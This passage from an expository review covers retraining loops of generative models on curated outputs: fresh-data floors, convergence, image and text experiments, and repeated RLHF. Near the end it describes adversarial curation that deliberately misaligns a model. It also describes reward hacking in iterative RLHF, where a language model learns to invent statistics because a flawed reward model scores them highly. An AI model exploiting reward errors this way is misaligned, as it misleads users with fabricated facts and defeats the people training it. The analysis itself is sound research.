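If a tenth of the training data is fresh and half of that is long answers, long answers never fall below 5% of the output. This holds for any pool size K and any preference gap g, even if group 1 makes every selection. With two groups, a weighted average of H₁ and H₂ replaces H, and the minimum share is the same.

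Fresh data also makes the effects of an unlucky draw reversible. Suppose a training set of 500 items includes five fresh ones, drawn each round from a source that is half short answers and half long ones. All five will be short about 3% of the time, but the next round's five will probably include a long one. The starting model also matters less, because a style it never produced can enter through the fresh data.

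The floor can be very low. With 1% fresh data, evenly split, it is half a percent.

### One preference against the fresh data

Without curation, fresh data pulls the model back towards the real data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model starting near the best available fit to real data returns to that fit exponentially fast. This holds even when most of the training set is synthetic, provided that the best fit is close enough to the real data. With curation, repeated retraining settles on a compromise between the fresh data and the curator's preferences.

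For very large pools and a finite list of outputs, Wei and colleagues give an exact formula for the compromise. At rest, p_next equals p, and H(x) is exp r(x)/Z, where Z is the model's average exponential reward. Collecting the terms in p(x) gives

p*(x) = f · p_fresh(x) · Z / [Z − (1 − f) · exp r(x)]

Z is the one value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The first part of the formula is the floor, and the fraction is the boost from curation, which is largest for the outputs with the highest reward.

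In the running example, suppose only group 1 chooses, g = 1, and the fresh data is half short and half long answers. When half of each training set is fresh, Z is 2.16. The formula then puts the share of short answers at 0.25 × 2.16/(2.16 − 1.36), or about 67%, and the share of long answers at 33%. When a tenth is fresh, the share of short answers settles at 92%. The table also gives results for other fresh shares and for pools of two, which follow from the same update.

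| Fresh share | Floor for long answers | Short answers at rest, K = 2 | Short answers at rest, very large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| 10% | 5% | 89.4% | 92.3% |
| 50% | 25% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 45% | 51.3% | 52.5% |

In a closed loop with very large pools, the favoured style's share passes 92% between the second and third rounds and keeps rising. With 10% fresh data in every round, it settles at 92%. A stronger preference brings the disfavoured style closer to its floor but never below it. With half the data fresh and g = 3, long answers settle at 26%, just above the floor of 25%.

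### The curator's gain and its limits

Curators still get more of what they like. Ferbach and colleagues show in their Theorem 2.3 that, if the loop starts from the fresh distribution, the average exponential reward in every later round exceeds its starting value by at least

f² · (1 − f) · [(K − 1)/K] · (variance of exp r in the fresh data) / exp r*

where r* is the top reward. The guarantee is weak. In the example with half the data fresh and very large pools, it promises a rise of 0.03, whereas the average actually rises by 0.20 in the first round and by 0.30 in the long run. The promised rise also shrinks to zero as f does, although the actual long-run gain grows. Zhao and colleagues prove a better bound for very large pools, which guarantees an eventual rise of at least 0.14 in the same example.

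Theorem 2.4 of Ferbach and colleagues limits the movement away from the fresh data. If f is larger than 1 − 1/K, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the fresh data never exceeds

ln { f / [1 − K(1 − f)] }

This is because H can't exceed K. If every output is at most R times as common as in the fresh data, then after one round every output is at most f + (1 − f)KR times as common. When f is above the threshold, this recursion has a ceiling, given by the expression in curly brackets. For pairs and 75% fresh data, no output ever becomes more than 1.5 times as common as in the fresh data.

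For pools of four, the theorem applies only if more than three-quarters of the data is fresh. Below that threshold, the update still implies a cruder limit. If a share f of the data is fresh, the model's distribution can differ from that of the fresh data in at most 1 − f of its probability. At f = 10%, the limit is 90%, which still allows a large difference.

### Whether the starting point matters

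The floor keeps a style from disappearing, but it doesn't guarantee that the loop settles or that it reaches the same mix from every start. Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop does both for a finite pool if, again, f is larger than 1 − 1/K.

The proof compares two versions of the model that differ in, say, 1% of their output. If each pool has K candidates, we can match the two versions' pools candidate by candidate so that they differ at most K% of the time. The curator's picks can differ only when the pools do, so curation multiplies the difference by at most K. Mixing in the same fresh data, as a fraction f of the total, then multiplies the difference by 1 − f. If K(1 − f) is below 1, any two versions become more alike in every round and converge to the same model. With pools of four and 90% fresh data, the difference shrinks by at least 60% per round.

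This argument doesn't use the reward, so it also covers two groups with opposite tastes, or any other fixed rule for picking one of K candidates. But the required share of fresh data is high, at 50% for pairs, 75% for pools of four and 99% for pools of a hundred. Wei and colleagues' lemma for fixed preferences doesn't depend on pool size. If rewards can differ by at most 1, it requires about 96% fresh data, which is even stricter for small pools.

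These thresholds probably reflect the method of proof more than the loop itself. For very large pools, Zhao and colleagues use a different measure of distance and show that any positive fresh share is enough, as long as the fresh data includes some top-reward outputs. It would be odd if pools of a hundred needed 99% fresh data while unlimited pools needed almost none. Zhao and colleagues do not establish what happens to finite pools below the threshold.

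With two styles and one fixed preference, the share of short answers in the next training set rises with their current share a, along a concave curve. If the fresh data contains both styles, the next share is above a when a = 0 and below a when a = 1, so the two are equal at exactly one point. The share converges to that point from any starting value, for any pool size and any positive f.

However, with several preferences, a small share of fresh data can lead to more than one outcome. Suppose the owner and the public in the sequential loop have opposite gaps of 1, and each chooses from pairs drawn from the results of the other's choices. If each full round adds 1% fresh data, evenly split, the loop ends with either 2.5% or 97.6% short answers, depending on where it started. With 10% fresh data, it ends near 70% short answers from every start.

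The loop may also never settle. Suppose three equal groups have rankings of three outputs that form a cycle, and each group always picks the output it ranks higher from any pair. If the fresh data contains equal amounts of the three outputs, their shares settle at a third each only when f is above about 1.8%. Below that, the shares keep rising and falling in turn, though no output disappears.

Zhao and colleagues also study the effect of small errors in the rewards. In a closed loop, even a tiny lasting advantage eventually determines which of two tied styles wins. With 10% fresh data, an even split and very large pools, an advantage of 0.01 raises the favoured style's share to only 52%, and one of 0.1 raises it to 69%. For pairs and 75% fresh data, their general bound implies that reward errors of up to 0.1 shift at most 2.5% of the output.

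They call it "superalignment" when a loop has this stability and also raises the average exponential reward above its starting level. The definition does not depend on how the gain is divided, so a loop can meet it even if group 1 makes every selection and members of group 2 get fewer of the answers they like.

### What the fresh data contains

Suppose group 1 makes 30% of the selections from pairs, with g = 1 for both groups. In a closed loop, short answers disappear. If 10% of each training set is fresh data and half of the fresh answers are short, short answers settle at 22% of the output. If only 10% of the fresh answers are short, short answers settle at 4%. The curators and their preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from which fresh data was chosen.

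Neither survival nor a unique outcome therefore guarantees fair representation. A style that is missing from the fresh data has no guaranteed minimum share of the output. Fresh data can also limit a style that most people want. If half the data is fresh and all the fresh answers are long, short answers can never exceed half of the output, even if group 1 makes every selection.

Wei and colleagues turn the floor into a method for choosing fresh data. If a developer wants a category to keep at least a share θ of the output, it is enough for that category to make up θ/f of the fresh data. They tested this on images in ten categories, with the aim of keeping four categories at 8% or more each. The four floors add up to 32%, so this method needs at least 32% fresh data, however the developer composes it. (Preferences drifted slowly in their experiment, but the floor doesn't depend on preferences.)

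Pictures in the four protected categories were assumed to cost much more to collect than common ones. The method set the share of fresh data at 33%, nearly all of it from the protected categories. After 20 rounds, each of these categories made up between 8.4% and 11.3% of the output. With 50% fresh data spread evenly over all ten categories, each protected category ended with between 5.9% and 7.7%. Even spreading worked at 80% fresh data, but it cost about 50% more per round than the designed mix.

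### Keeping the old data

In the setups described so far, each round replaces the previous training set. A developer can instead keep all the earlier data and add to it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists accumulating data this way and adding new real data in each round as the two main remedies for copying error.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* explains why accumulation helps, using a sequence of linear regressions in which each model is fitted to data generated by earlier ones. When new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. When data accumulates, the data from round i makes up 1/i of the training set when it arrives, and its contribution to the squared error is 1/i² of the first round's. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times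 that of the first model.

Models can lose information even when the error is bounded. When the same researchers trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulation kept the main differences, such as gender, but the models seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulation takes in too much synthetic data and produces a worse final model than training on real data alone.

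If each round adds synthetic data but no new real data, the original set makes up a shrinking share of the training data. When each round adds as much synthetic data as the original set contained, that share falls to 10% after nine rounds and 1% after 99. The minimum probability that the original data gives each output shrinks at the same rate, so the guarantee that outputs survive when fresh data is a constant share of the training data no longer applies.

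In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) let real and generated data accumulate, with real data making up a fixed share f of the new data in each round. They prove that, under fairly general conditions on the learning method, the model converges to the distribution of the real data. If f is small, the error after t rounds shrinks roughly as t^(−f). At f = 10%, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds, so convergence can be too slow to help in practice.

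These accumulation theorems concern unselected model outputs. Wang and colleagues list selection and editing by users as an open problem, but we can work out what curation does in the running example.

Suppose group 1 makes every selection (g = 1) from very large pools, and each round adds as much curated output as the original set contained. Each model then moves in the same direction as in the closed loop, but the steps get smaller as the dataset grows. From an even start, short answers make up 84% of the output after ten rounds, 96% after 100 and 99% after 1,000. If each round's output replaced the earlier data instead, they would pass 99.99% by the tenth round. Accumulation therefore delays dominance but does not prevent it, as in the sequential loop that kept all earlier picks.

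If a constant share of each addition is fresh, accumulating data instead of replacing it changes only how fast the loop settles. The loop still settles at 67% when half of each addition is fresh and at 92% when a tenth is, because further additions don't change a mix that a round of replacement would leave unchanged.

Probabilists study similar processes as urn models, in which someone repeatedly adds balls to an urn according to the colours already in it. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) describes a recommendation system with one user and two items. If reinforcement grows less than proportionally with past clicks, the items' shares of the clicks balance out, but if it grows more than proportionally, one item ends up with all the clicks. Accumulated training data behaves much the same way. Keeping old picks protects a style only if curators select it more often than its current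 share when it becomes rare.

### When the fresh data isn't fresh

New data from the web includes curated outputs of earlier models, which are part of the retraining loop and therefore not fresh. If these outputs make up a share c of the supposedly fresh data, a nominal fresh share of f is actually f(1 − c).

For example, a developer may believe that half of each training set is fresh. If four-fifths of that half is recent model outputs chosen by people with group 1's tastes, only 10% of the training set is fresh. Short answers then settle at 92% instead of the 67% the developer would expect. If the contaminated part keeps growing until almost no outside data is left, the minimum share of long answers falls towards zero.

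The people who post outputs may have different tastes from the developer's raters. Suppose the raters all belong to group 1 and supply half the training data, while members of group 2 chose all the model outputs in the other half. The loop is closed, but it is equivalent to two groups sharing each round with q = 0.5. With very large pools and equal gaps, short and long answers settle at 50% each. Contaminated web data can thus preserve a style that the developer's raters dislike, but only while enough people keep posting it.

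Human-made data can also be biased. Wang and colleagues show that their loop converges to the biased distribution if the real data has a constant bias, and that it recovers from early bias if later data becomes more representative. The speed of recovery is limited by how quickly the data improves. This requires a continuing supply of data from outside the loop, and they note that synthetic content is often hard to identify reliably. A developer may therefore know what share of the training data came from the web without knowing the value of f.

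## Experiments: retraining small image and text generators

The theory assumes that each new model copies the curated data perfectly. Real models don't, so several of the researchers who proved the theorems also tested the retraining loop on small generators. With one preference, the results are close to what the theorems predict. The runs with several preferences are harder to interpret. In the most detailed set of these runs, the minority's favourite outputs almost disappear even when its preference guides 30% of the selections.

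### One preference

Ferbach and colleagues began with points on a plane, arranged in eight clusters. The reward was highest within a distance of 1 from the centre of one cluster and fell steeply beyond that distance. The generator was a small diffusion model, a program that learns to turn random noise into data step by step. In each round the model produced 10,000 points, a simulated curator compared them in pairs, and the 5,000 winners became the next training set. Within five rounds the model collapsed onto the favoured cluster.

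Theory predicts roughly this speed. If the favoured cluster starts with an eighth of the points and wins every pair in which it appears, it holds 88% after four rounds of curation and 99% after five.

They repeated the run with real data making up half of each training set. The output then stayed stable, with more points than before in the favoured cluster. Under the update rule for fresh data, that cluster should settle at about 35% of the output, nearly three times its share of the real data. A second toy dataset, two interlocking crescents, behaved the same way, with only one crescent left after the closed loop and both kept when real data was added.

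The larger test used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats. The generator, a flow-matching model, was first trained on the 50,000 training photographs. In each round it made 50,000 images, and the curator kept 2,500. The curator was a formula that set each image's reward at five times the probability an image classifier gave to "airplane". Over ten rounds, airplanes displaced the other nine classes and the average reward rose steadily.

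The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real photographs, got much worse. Ferbach and colleagues attribute this mostly to the missing classes. Precision, which measures how realistic individual images are, went up. Retraining therefore reduced variety, with no clear sign that it made individual images worse.

The paper doesn't give the pool size for these runs. In the runs with clusters, the pool size was two, which equalled the ratio of generated to retained points. If the same held for CIFAR-10, the pool size would be 20. But with a pool of 20, the share of airplanes should have risen from 10% to about 82% in one round and past 99% in the next. In the experiment, it reached its maximum only at the end of the loop. Either the pools were smaller, or each retrained model generated a smaller share of airplanes than its training data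 contained.

### A preference that nobody intended

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, the reward was 15 times the classifier's highest class probability. This formula favours clear images but no particular class. The class proportions still kept drifting apart, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

Ferbach and colleagues ran this experiment three times and got nearly the same curves, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer who filters for image clarity could therefore end up with a model that favors certain subjects, even though nobody asked for them. The dominant preference in such a loop may come from how the measuring tool scores images.

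Adding real data largely prevented the drift. The classes stayed close to equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. In this run, real photographs made up two-thirds of each training set. Each class accounts for a tenth of CIFAR-10, so under perfect retraining the real photographs alone guarantee every class at least about 6.7% of the output. The design therefore prevented any class from disappearing, and the run doesn't show whether a smaller share of real data would have the same effect.

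### Two to five equal preferences

Falahati and colleagues used the same kind of generator and classifier but gave the curator several preferences, each favoring one class and drawn at random, as in their theory. They retrained the model 25 times without fresh data and measured the entropy of the classes in its output. The entropy would be 2.30 if all ten classes were equally common. The table's third column converts entropy into the number of equally common classes that would produce it.

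| Preferences, equally weighted | Class entropy | Equivalent number of classes | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.032 | 1.0 | 100.0 |
| Two | 1.098 | 3.0 | 77.6 |
| Three | 1.357 | 3.9 | 64.2 |
| Four | 1.670 | 5.3 | 44.5 |
| Five | 1.687 | 5.4 | 35.9 |

Equal preferences prevented collapse onto a single class, but the entropy is higher than the theory predicts. Two preferences should leave two classes, which can't have an entropy above 0.69. An entropy of 1.098 means that at least 8% of the images fell outside both favoured classes. All the other runs with several preferences also exceed their predicted maximums. Perhaps the remaining classes had not finished disappearing, or the model produced blends of two classes that the classifier assigned to a third. The share of each class would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

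The paper also presents the falling FID as an improvement in image quality. That is doubtful, because Ferbach and colleagues found that FID on the same dataset depends mostly on class proportions. A model that produces five classes is closer to the real mix than a model that produces one, even if its individual images are no better. Another measure in the paper, the divergence from an equal mix of classes, is 2.30 minus the entropy, so it adds no independent evidence.

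Falahati and colleagues repeated the experiment with three learned reward models: PickScore, ImageReward and the LAION aesthetic predictor. These models estimate how much people would like an image, so they are closer to human taste than a class probability is. The FID was between 60 and 72 with curation by a single model, between 52 and 58 with equal mixtures of two, and about 44 with a mixture of all three.

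A reward model's scores stayed varied mainly when the curation used that model. When it used PickScore and ImageReward, aesthetic scores became almost as uniform as under a single reward. Uniform scores can be high or low, so this doesn't show that people with the excluded taste were worse off.

### Unequal preferences and the survival threshold

In the most informative CIFAR-10 runs, two preferences had unequal shares of the selections. When the smaller share was 10%, 20% or 30%, class entropy ended close to zero, about where it ended with a single preference. At 40%, it ended at 0.791. Falahati and colleagues describe this as partial collapse towards the dominant preference.

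The survival threshold might explain the jump between 30% and 40%, since a minority's style disappears if its preference share is too small for the pool size K and the preference gap g. Here g is approximately γ, the scale by which the researchers multiplied the class probability. The paper doesn't give K or γ for these runs, even in the appendix.

If K was 20, the ratio of generated to retained images, and γ was 5, as in the airplane experiment of Ferbach and colleagues, the threshold is

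(e⁵ + 19) / [20 · (e⁵ + 1)], or about 5.6%

A larger γ lowers it only to 5%. A class preferred in 10% of the selections should then have stayed at 7% or 8% of the output. So the survival threshold does not explain the collapse under the most natural reading of the set-up.

A pool of three, which has a threshold of about one-third, would fit much better. The next table compares the reported entropies with predictions for two pool sizes. The predictions assume perfect retraining for 25 rounds, ten equally common classes at the start, and curators who always pick their favourite class when the pool contains it.

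| Minority's preference share | Reported entropy | Predicted, K = 20 | Predicted, K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.113 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 30% | 0.036 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.791 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 1.098 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The minority class would nearly vanish even at 40% with a pool of two, and it would survive at 30% with a pool of four. Still, a pool of three is only a guess that happens to fit, and it would mean the curator looked at just 7,500 of the 50,000 images.

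A reward scale of about 1 is another candidate, because it would put the threshold at 29% even for a pool of 20, but it would also give a much higher entropy than 0.036. The loop would move slowly at that scale, so a minority with 30% of the selections would still have several percent of the images after 25 rounds.

Imperfect training may also be responsible. A neural network retrained on a small, unbalanced set might generate the rare class less often than it appears in that set. If the network lost a fixed proportion of the rare images in every round, the minority would need a larger preference share to compensate. Random sampling is a less likely cause, because a minority with 10% of the selections contributes about 250 of the 2,500 training images, which is too many to disappear by chance.

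The results are also noisy. A preference share of 20% left more variety than one of 30%, which none of these explanations predicts. The paper gives a single figure for each setting, with no measure of spread. Still, these runs are the best experimental evidence in this group of papers that one preference can dominate while another is still used for selection, although the paper mainly argues that several preferences prevent collapse.

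### Points on a plane

Minority preferences did survive in a simpler simulation by Falahati and colleagues. The outputs were points on a plane, with the two preferences centred on (2, 2) and (8, 8). For preference shares from 10% to 90%, the final split closely followed q.

This was an easy case. The reward was minus the squared distance from the favourite point, so each group valued its own favourite 72 points above the other's, unless the simulation rescaled the rewards. The larger gap in the running example was 3. With 100 candidates per selection, the survival threshold is about 1%. From the tenth round on, the researchers also fitted a model with exactly two clusters, which could easily represent the predicted outcome. The same model still collapsed when all selection used a single reward, so the design didn't force two clusters to survive.

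They then moved the favourites closer together. At a distance of about 2, the variance of the rewards dropped sharply and the clusters began to merge into a compromise. At this distance, each group rates the other's favourite 4 points below its own, so it would still choose its own about 98% of the time. But both groups rate the midpoint only 1 point below their favourites, which makes it a strong compromise.

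A separate numerical check compared the final split under the large-pool update with the leakage bounds. Every reported share fell inside its bounds. According to the text, the bounds tighten as the distance grows, but the published rows for distances 2 and 4 are identical to three decimal places, which rounding couldn't explain. The rows labelled 0.2 and 0.8 also contain values that fit preference shares of 0.25 and 0.75, the figures in the text, so those labels may have been rounded.

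The paper's pool-size experiment used a reward scale of 10 and didn't track minority survival. At that scale, the survival threshold falls from 6% for a pool of 16 to 0.1% for a pool of 1,024.

### Short and long texts

For text, Falahati and colleagues trained a small six-layer GPT-2-type model on passages from Wikipedia. One preference favoured a length of T_A words and the other T_B words, and each applied to half the selections. The reward was minus the number of words by which a text missed the target. In each of 20 rounds, the model trained on 200 selected texts and generated 200 new ones, and those that passed the same selection rule joined the pool.

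The lengths stayed more varied when the targets were further apart. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model spreads its outputs between the two objectives instead of converging on one compromise length.

A length halfway between the targets is worth exactly half the preference gap to each group, and the theory predicts that such a compromise always disappears when the pools are very large. The other lengths in between disappear too, so the model should end with two peaks, one at each target, and an entropy of 0.69 however far apart the targets are. If entropy keeps rising as the targets move apart, the texts must be spread over many lengths.

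A wide spread of lengths can leave both groups with few of the texts they want. If the texts were evenly distributed over 20 different lengths, entropy would be 3.0, far above the value for two peaks, yet only a tenth of the texts would have a length that either group wanted. The entropy curves therefore show that the model kept generating texts of more than one length for 20 rounds, but not that each group got the texts it preferred. Since the two preferences always had equal shares, the experiment also doesn't test whether a minority preference survives.

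### Helpfulness and safety

A further experiment by Falahati and colleagues resembles commercial practice more closely. In each of 30 rounds, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, answered 500 prompts. A reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, and another program estimated how likely they were to be safe. The language model then trained on the selected answers.

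Selecting answers only for helpfulness made them less safe, and vice versa. When each reward guided half the selections, both scores stayed competitive, and about 60% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 47% to 49% under a single reward. Perplexity on text outside the training data also rose less, by roughly 6 instead of 8 or 9.

This suggests that mixing rewards can help even when training is imperfect. But the conflict is milder than the one between short and long answers, because an answer can be both helpful and safe. The loop could satisfy both rewards by concentrating on such answers, just as it can settle on medium-length answers that two groups both accept. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about groups that want incompatible things, and because it weights the rewards equally, it again doesn't cover minority preferences.

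### An owner and a public

The experiments in *The Alignment Game* apply two preferences in sequence, the owner's and then the public's. Falahati and colleagues first simulated points on a plane. The owner and the public each gave the same reward to every point inside a circle of radius 1, and outside the circle the reward fell with distance from its edge. In each of 100 rounds, the owner selected 100 points from the dataset, a model trained on them and generated 200 new ones, and the public picked 50 of these to add to the dataset.

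When the circles coincided, the points gathered inside the shared circle. When they partly overlapped, the points gathered in the overlap. When they were separate, the points ended up in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best. The paper's theorems predict all three outcomes, but the third is also consistent with a different account.

In the simulation, the public's picks enter the owner's pool, so the two rewards should roughly add together. The separate circles were centred three units apart on a horizontal line. The sum of the rewards is highest at two points, where the edge of each circle is nearest the other circle. If both parties choose equally sharply, the sum is the same at both points, and a small advantage can decide between them.

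The owner chose 100 points from at least 1,000, while the public chose 50 from 200, so the owner could change the mix more in each round. The outcome may therefore reflect the owner's greater selectivity rather than any priority due to its role. One could test this by giving the public the larger pool and seeing whether the points move to the public's circle.

The same paper also reports retraining GPT-2 models on sentences, with the owner and the public preferring different word counts. The owner selected 1,000 sentences, the model produced 2,000 responses, and the public kept half of them. When both instead wanted exactly four words, the average length reached four within ten rounds.

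The ranges for the other two scenarios differ between the text and the figure caption:

| Scenario | Ranges in the text (owner; public) | Ranges in the caption (owner; public) | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial overlap | 2–4 words; 4–6 words | 1–3 words; 3–5 words | About 3–4 words |
| No overlap | 1–3 words; 5–6 words | 3–4 words; 5–6 words | About 4 words |

The discrepancy affects what the second scenario shows. With the caption's ranges, four words is the length in the owner's preferred range that is closest to what the public wants, as the paper's theorem predicts. With the ranges in the text, four words lies outside both parties' ranges, which would look like a compromise and count against the theorem. The caption is probably right, because the discussion of the results also gives the owner's preferred range as three to four words.

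The average length is also a weak measure, because an average of four words could mean that every response has four words, or that half have three and half have five. In the second case, by the caption's ranges, the public would get its own favourites half the time.

### Preferences that change with exposure

In all these experiments, the curators' tastes stayed fixed. Wei and colleagues instead let users' preferences move, in each round, part of the way towards the average features of the model's current output. They prove that in a closed loop of this kind, any output will become the only one produced if it starts with a large enough lead both in the model's output and in the users' taste.

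The running example shows how this differs from a fixed preference. Suppose all users start with a gap of 0.2 in favour of short answers and choose from very large pools. Each round, their gap moves a fifth of the way towards a value set by the model's output. That value is 2 if all answers are short, 0 if the two styles are equally common, and −2 if all are long.

If the model starts with an even mix, short answers make up 99.8% of the output after ten rounds. With a fixed gap of 0.2, they would make up only 88%.

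If only 20% of the answers are short at the start, however, the model's early output leads the users to prefer long answers after a single round, and long answers take over. With a fixed gap of 0.2, short answers would eventually have become dominant from the same starting mix.

Wei and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10 with two types of image generator, and on news articles with GPT-2, and report that the results support it. The users were simulated, with tastes that follow a formula, so the experiments can show that drifting preferences produce lock-in, but not how quickly people's tastes change.

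### Attackers and second models

Some curators may deliberately select outputs they don't want the model to produce. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and colleagues report as their main finding that such curation can systematically misalign the model, while real data improves its robustness.

In the running example, attackers are a second group with a strong opposite preference. If honest users choose from pairs with a gap of 1 in favour of short answers, they pick the short answer from a mixed pair 73% of the time. If attackers always pick a long answer when they can, they prevail once their share of the selections exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.731, or about 32%.

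Models can also learn from one another's outputs. According to Wei and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues had found that even well-meant curation may backfire when several models interact, and that real data helps the process converge. So a company that selects data carefully for its own model may not control the result if the model also trains on other models' outputs.

### Shared limits of the experiments

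Nearly all the curators in these experiments are classifiers or formulas. They follow Bradley–Terry choice because the researchers programmed them to, so the results can't show whether people choose this way. In the runs with simultaneous preferences, the program also fixes each preference's share of the selections, which is the quota that protects minorities in the theory. People might select less often when the outputs they like become rare, but the groups in these runs don't.

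The generators are small, and it is unclear which way this biases the results. A larger model might retain rare outputs better, but it might also copy the curator's preferences more accurately and so lose the alternatives sooner.

Ferbach and colleagues ran most of their image experiments only once because of the computing time required. They report that 20 rounds of retraining on CIFAR-10 took about 22 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

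The most serious limitation for the question of dominance is the reliance on entropy. If one group wants airplanes and another wants cats, a model that makes half frogs and half ships has the same entropy as one that makes half airplanes and half cats. Falahati and colleagues report average rewards for the two-dimensional points and the language model. For CIFAR-10 with unequal preferences, where the minority seems to lose, they report neither average rewards nor the share of each class.

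## Experiments: repeated preference training of language models

Chatbot developers usually use RLHF rather than only training models to copy the winning outputs, and many repeat it with comparisons of the new model's answers. Some studies of such training observe a single round, which shows how far one round moves the model but not the effect of many. Others run several rounds, but seldom with more than one preference.

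### From 60/40 to 100/0 in one round

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "preference collapse" for training that leaves a model virtually ignoring minority preferences. In its simplest example, 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model records this split by giving the first answer a slightly higher reward, but a language model that maximises only reward will then give that answer every time. The same happens with a 60/40 split, because maximisation always selects the answer with the higher reward, whatever the size of the lead.

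With the usual penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model, the result for two answers is

odds after training = odds in the original model × (odds among raters)^(1/β)

If 60% of raters prefer answer 1, the odds among raters are 1.5. The table shows how often the trained model gives answer 1 rather than answer 2.

| Original model's split | Answer 1 after training, β = 1 | Answer 1 after training, β = 0.1 |
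|---|---|---|
| 99/1 | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 50/50 | 60% | 98.3% |
| 10/90 | 14% | 87% |
| 1/99 | 1.5% | 37% |

With a weak penalty, training pushes an evenly split model close to 100/0. A stronger penalty avoids that but preserves the original model's tendencies. In the bottom row, the model almost never gives the answer that most raters prefer, so preference collapse can also favour the minority. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other divergences from the same family doesn't remove this bias, and that stopping training early only reduces it.

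Ten rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1 if each round's penalty is relative to the previous round's model, as in the curation loop.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided real starting models are by generating pairs of answers with Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two language models from Meta. The models' relative probabilities for the two answers were mostly near 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length is partly responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each extra word has a probability of one half, ten extra words make a text about a thousand times less likely.

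The measurement is weaker evidence about opinions than it looks, because a model may very rarely give one exact long answer and still give thousands of different long answers with the same message. To find out whether an opinion has disappeared, researchers would have to group the answers by message.

### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a bonus for variety. The developer looks for the model π that maximises the average of

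r(y) − log π(y)

over the model's answers y. The second term is larger for rare answers, and its average is the entropy of the output. By the same argument as for standard RLHF, the best π is proportional to exp r(y). If the reward model has learned a 60/40 preference between two answers, the trained model gives them in the ratio 60 to 40.

The original model doesn't appear in this target, so in theory a second round with the same reward model would change nothing, whereas standard RLHF would sharpen the preference again. Xiao and colleagues trained for only one round, so they didn't test this.

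The first attempt produced gibberish. OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless, and the reward model probably didn't score them low enough to exclude them. A revised version applied the bonus only to answers to which the original model assigns a reasonably high probability, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

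The revised method produced readable text and brought the language models closer to the reward model. The average divergence between the language model's and the reward model's preferences over pairs of answers fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. The mismatch is still large. A language model would also have a divergence of 1.57 if it were certain that one answer was better and the reward model gave that answer only a 21% chance of being preferred.

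The target itself is also a problem, because the method matches preferences between individual answers. This is the same as matching opinions only if each opinion has equally many phrasings. Suppose 60% of raters prefer tea to coffee, and the model has three ways of recommending tea and one of recommending coffee. Matching makes each tea answer 1.5 times as likely as the coffee answer, so 82% of all answers recommend tea.

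### How much variety preference training removes

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes the loss of variety in RLHF to reward maximisation, much as Xiao and colleagues do, and notes that many studies have found a substantial loss despite the penalty. But not all of this loss comes from preferences. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, called Think and Instruct, through the same three stages of training. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers. The second is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The third is reinforcement learning.

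The Instruct models lost most of their variety during DPO. The Think models had already lost most of theirs during supervised fine-tuning, before training used any preference comparisons. DPO slightly increased variety in the Think models on three mathematics and coding tasks, and in the Instruct models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The losses were greatest on easy tasks with one dominant way of solving them, where perhaps nobody would miss the alternatives. The trained models also kept a varied vocabulary while expressing the same content, so counting distinct words would not have detected much of the change. The models went through the training stages only once, and their later answers were never fed back into the training data.

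### A reward model that learns from its own pupil

In repeated RLHF, the developer retrains the reward model on comparisons of the current language model's answers to keep it accurate for the kind of text that the language model now produces. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that this retraining can instead create a loop that reinforces the reward model's errors.

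They split the reward model's score for an answer into two parts, the answer's true value to people and an error:

r(y) = U(y) + error(y)

Training raises the reward model's score whether that score reflects people's preferences or the reward model's errors. Suppose people would score a plain answer 2 and an answer with invented statistics 1, but the reward model, trained on few examples of invented statistics, scores the second answer 3. The language model then learns to invent statistics. These answers make up more of the data for the next reward model, which may well score them correctly. By then the language model has changed, and further training shifts it toward other kinds of answers that the new reward model still scores too highly.

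Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse. (*Diverse Preference Optimization* uses the same phrase for loss of variety.) It differs from dominance by one group because a set of mistakes spreads, rather than one group's preference. In the running example, answers with invented statistics could displace both short and long plain answers, and neither group would get what it wants.

Gauthier and colleagues treat the two models as players in a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The language model is the leader, since its answers determine what the reward model learns next. They calculate how the leader's expected reward changes, accounting for the follower's response. This gives the usual gradient, which describes how to increase the current reward, plus a "parameter-steering" term, omitted in standard RLHF, for the effect of current answers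 on the future reward model.

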